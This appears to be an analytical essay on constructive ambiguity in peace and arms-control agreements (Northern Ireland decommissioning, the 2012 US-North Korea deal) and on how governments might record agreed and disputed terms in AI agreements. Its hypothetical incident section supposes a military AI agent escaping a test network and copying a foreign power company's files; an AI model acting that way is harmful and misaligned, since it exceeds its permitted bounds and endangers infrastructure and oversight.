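The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 largely ended a thirty-year conflict in Northern Ireland between unionists, who want to remain in the United Kingdom, and republicans, who want a united Ireland. One of the hardest questions was when the Irish Republican Army (IRA), the main republican armed group, would give up its weapons, a step negotiators called decommissioning.

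A draft in the Quill Project's archive would have required decommissioning to begin as soon as the agreement came into force. The final text, in the British-Irish Council's *Agreement reached in the Multi-Party negotiations*, has no starting date. The parties promised to "use any influence they may have" to achieve decommissioning within two years of the referendums on the agreement, "in the context of the implementation of the overall settlement". Sinn Féin, the IRA's political ally, could argue that it had promised only to use its influence and that other reforms had to proceed at the same time, while unionists could point to the two-year timeframe.

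Jonathan Powell, British prime minister Tony Blair's chief of staff, later admitted that the text was "creatively ambiguous", according to *Creatively Ambiguous* in the London Review of Books. Republicans could take it to mean that they did not have to disarm, while unionists took it to mean that disarmament was essential.

Voters approved the agreement in May 1998, so the two years ended in May 2000. The IRA first put weapons beyond use in October 2001 and finished in 2005. The new government, in which unionists and republicans were to share power, did not start work until December 1999, and London suspended it several times.

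It is unclear how much of this delay the wording caused. In *The Rocky Road to Decommissioning*, Leahy (2025) mainly blames the British government and unionists for being slow to reform the police, reduce the army's presence and share power. Other historians he discusses think the IRA kept its weapons to extract concessions. On either account the parties were bargaining over interests, which a clearer sentence would not have changed. But the vague sentence let each side accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

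Mitchell (2009) concludes in *Cooking the Fudge* that ambiguity aided political progress but did not help relations between the two communities. That is a plausible drawback of a text that two groups of voters had approved for incompatible reasons. The ambiguity was probably still justified, since republicans had refused for years to disarm before other reforms and would very likely have rejected the draft's starting date.

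### Which disagreements can stay vague?

Both cases make ambiguity look somewhat worse than it is, because researchers tend to notice vague clauses that cause trouble. They are unlikely to study a clause that two governments read differently for thirty years but never had to apply.

These cases suggest that a disagreement left open is riskier when there is little time to resolve it. Israel and Jordan had weeks to settle the drought dispute, and the water stayed in the lake while they argued. The parties in Northern Ireland had years. An official who learns at night that a foreign AI agent has entered a power company's network has hours to decide whether the event meets the threshold for a warning. If the two governments have read that threshold differently, they will discover it during the incident.

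Vague wording is easiest to defend for names, such as "AI" or "super intelligence", and for principles that nobody has to apply under pressure. If negotiators cannot agree on what counts as an incident, they will usually do better to record both definitions than to hide the difference with vague wording, unless doing so would lose them the whole agreement.

### Public and confidential records

In principle, the two governments could publish the vague sentence and keep a confidential shared note of what each takes it to mean. This could protect negotiators at home without leaving either government confused about what the other meant.

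A private document can instead make a disagreement worse, as one did in Northern Ireland. To win the support of David Trimble, the leader of the largest unionist party, Blair gave him a private letter about decommissioning. Trimble claimed the letter required decommissioning to begin before power-sharing. Blair disagreed, and a senior Irish official, David Donoghue, said the letter had no legal standing and contradicted the agreement. Leahy thinks the unionists misled themselves. Whoever was right, republicans had never accepted the letter, so Trimble was relying on a promise from Blair, who could not make the IRA give up its weapons.

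An unwritten understanding fails in a different way. According to a Jordanian account cited by Dombrowsky, Israel recognised during the water talks that the outcome would not prejudice the rights of others, especially the Palestinians. The treaty omits this, so the Palestinians have no text to quote.

The Standing Consultative Commission had a better arrangement, because both governments took part in its private exchanges and each knew what the other had heard. A confidential note is much safer if every party to the agreement has the same copy.

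For AI agreements, governments would probably do best to publish whatever outsiders have to act on, together with the status of every item. Companies cannot report incidents to their governments under a definition they have not seen. The governments can keep other details in a shared confidential annex, such as how they detect intrusions or where a model's defences are weak. They could also put politically awkward interpretations there, but voters and legislators would then judge the agreement without knowing what it means. The evidence for this approach is thin because it comes from a handful of cases.

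### Does writing down a disagreement give permission?

If a record states that State B does not accept a restriction, B could later quote that entry as permission to ignore the restriction. On this view, it is safer to leave the matter unclear and keep B guessing about how others would react.

A 2012 deal between the United States and North Korea is a useful test because the two governments disagreed on an important point and published nothing about the disagreement. Their diplomats met in Beijing in February but did not draft a common text, and on 29 February each government issued its own statement. The US State Department's *US Statement on US-DPRK Bilateral Discussions* (2012) announced that North Korea would suspend "long-range missile launches", nuclear tests and nuclear activities at its Yongbyon site. North Korea's statement also promised to suspend long-range missile launches.

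Sixteen days later, North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite, on a rocket that uses much of the same technology as a long-range missile. According to Arms Control Today's *N. Korean Launch Plan Puts Deal at Risk* (2012), the US State Department said it had made clear in the talks that any satellite launch would be "a deal-breaker". North Korea replied that it had consistently explained satellites were not included.

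Both governments may have been telling the truth. In Arms Control Wonk's *Rockets and the Leap Day Deal* (2012), the arms-control expert Jeffrey Lewis pointed out that telling North Korea something did not mean that it had agreed. He also noticed that the North Korean statement lacked the words "of any kind", which had probably made a 1999 promise cover space launches.

North Korea went ahead with the launch in April. After the UN Security Council condemned it, North Korea declared that it was no longer bound by the deal, according to CFR's *Tough UN Presidential Statement and North Korea's Defiant Response*.

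North Korea thus treated the disagreement as permission even though nobody had recorded it. A written entry would have made its argument a little stronger, but it would also have forced the United States to decide, before promising 240,000 tons of food aid, whether it wanted a deal that did not cover satellites. Lewis thought North Korea's leaders had understood the American position and launched anyway, so a record would probably not have stopped the rocket, though it would have kept American officials from announcing an agreement they did not have.

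The objection is stronger when a government holds back because it is unsure how its rival will react. It is hard to know how often this happens, since such restraint leaves no incident to study. Negotiators can reduce the risk by adding two sentences to any disputed entry. One would state that recording a position does not mean accepting it, and the other would require a party to give notice before it acts on its own reading. The party could still act, but the other side would have a chance to respond first.

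### A worked record

In the following illustrative record, State A, State B, their positions and all the terms are invented. The document is a political commitment, so it uses "will" instead of "shall" and states that it is not binding under international law.

| Item | State A | State B | If another item fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Agreed | Agreed | Continues |
| Testing before release | Accepts the wording; "release" includes use inside the developer's company | Accepts the wording; "release" means access for the public | Continues |
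| Human control of military use | Disputed: wants human approval | Disputed: wants human involvement | Talks continue |
| Security of model weights | Deferred to the first review | Deferred to the first review | Stays on the agenda |
| Limit on training compute | Disputed: wants 10²⁶ FLOP | Disputed: wants 10²⁷ FLOP, and no limit before weights are secure | Waits for the item on model weights |

Each item also needs a full entry. The table below gives the entries for incident notification, which both states accept, and human control, which they dispute.

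| Field | Incident notification | Human control of military use |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | "Each party will notify the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system operated from its territory has entered a network in the other's territory without authorisation, whether or not it caused damage." | "A human will [approve (State A)] [be involved in (State B)] each decision to use force in which an AI system takes part." |
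| Status for each party | A: agreed. B: agreed | A: rejects "be involved in". B: rejects "approve" |
| Each party's reading of disputed terms | None disputed. Both count the 24 hours from when any government body learns of the entry | "Use of force": A includes cyber operations against infrastructure; B includes only physical attacks. "Involved": for B, setting the system's rules beforehand is enough |
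| Checking method | Unannounced test messages each month; each party compares warnings with its own network logs. No method for incidents that leave no trace | None. Each party publishes its military directive |
| After a breach | An explanation within 72 hours, then a meeting of technical staff within 10 days. If that fails, the other party may suspend exchanges on testing methods, but not its own warnings | No breach is possible before the wording is agreed. A party will give 30 days' notice before it changes its directive. This entry does not mean that either accepts the other's reading |
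| Review date | After 12 months. The item stays in force during the review | After 6 months. If the parties still disagree, they update their positions |
| Survival | Continues even if every other item fails | Talks continue if other items fail. Failure to agree here does not affect incident notification |

### One incident, handled twice

Suppose State A's army is testing an AI agent in a cyber exercise. The agent escapes the test network, enters the computers of a power company in State B and copies some files, but switches nothing off. The army discovers this at nine o'clock on a Monday morning.

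If the record exists, A has until nine on Tuesday to send a warning. The duty officer does not have to judge whether the incident is serious, because the wording covers intrusions that cause no damage. B's engineers compare the message with their logs. If A is late, B asks for an explanation, and both sides know what happens next. B's government may come under pressure to end all cooperation, but it can point to the entry that keeps warnings going if other cooperation ends, and continue to receive them.

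B cannot claim that A broke an agreement on human control, because there is none. But B can ask why no one approved this cyber operation, when A's own reading requires a human to approve any such operation against infrastructure. A would probably answer that an accident is not an operation. Both governments might then see that their next draft should cover accidents.

Without the record, A and B have only two published sentences: a channel exists for "serious AI incidents", and humans should be involved in military decisions. A's lawyers conclude that an intrusion without damage is not serious, so A sends nothing. B finds the copied files three weeks later and assumes that A was preparing an attack and hid it. Both governments quote the sentence about the channel in their own defence. B then suspends the channel, which was the only part of the agreement that could have helped.

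The comparison overstates the record's value because it assumes that A wants to comply. If A decided to hide the intrusion, the record would not force A to send the message. B would still find out late, but it could show that A had broken a specific promise, and neutral governments would find A's excuse about seriousness harder to believe.

### The evidence for each field

Every field responds to a problem that real negotiators have had.

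| Field | Documented problem |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | The United States and North Korea had no common text, so they never settled whether "missile launches" included satellites |
| Status for each party | The US statement covered a reactor at Yongbyon. North Korea's did not mention it, as Arms Control Wonk notes |
| Readings of disputed terms | Israel and Jordan made different assumptions about who would pay for desalination |
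| Checking method | Both 2012 statements provided for inspectors to monitor uranium enrichment, but only the American one had them check the reactor |
| After a breach | The water agreement had no procedure for resolving conflicts, so Jordan turned to threats and American mediation |
| Review date | The plan for Jordan's additional water was due within a year. The first partial agreement to supply it came only in May 1997 |
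| Survival | The United States had described its food aid to North Korea as unconnected with the nuclear issue, then said that it would reconsider the aid if the launch took place |

These cases show that the problems exist, but not that the fields would solve them. In 2012, reporters asked American officials within a day about the differences between the two statements. The State Department's spokeswoman replied, "We don't see any difference." A field for each party's status would have shown her the difference, but she might still have ignored it.

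The evidence is strongest for recording exact wording and readings of disputed terms. The disputes over "heavy" missiles, desalination and the satellite launch all began with a term the parties had not defined together, although in each case they also wanted different things. The Standing Consultative Commission, which cleared up several questions of fact, provides some evidence for recording the steps to follow after a breach.

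There is little evidence that review dates help, and they can do harm. Israel's deal to sell Jordan additional water, which began in 2021, had an end date. Ynet reports that the two countries have not renewed the deal since November 2025, and that a Jordanian analyst accuses Israel of undermining relations by delaying renewal. An end date lets the stronger party withhold renewal, so the invented entry on incidents stays in force during its review. *Design and Change in Transboundary Freshwater Agreements* (De Bruyne, Fischhendler and Haftel, 2020) studied whether clauses on duration and conflict resolution affect how water treaties change. But governments may amend a treaty because it works or because it has failed, so even a clear link would not show that the clauses help.

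The survival field is also largely untested, and it may remove a useful incentive. A government that knows it will keep receiving warnings has less to lose by breaking another item. In Northern Ireland, linking disarmament to other reforms delayed both, but republicans might not have disarmed at all without that link.

Each extra field also gives negotiators something else to argue about. If they have time to fill in only two, they should choose the exact wording and each party's reading of its disputed terms, because nobody can apply the other five without knowing what the parties promised.
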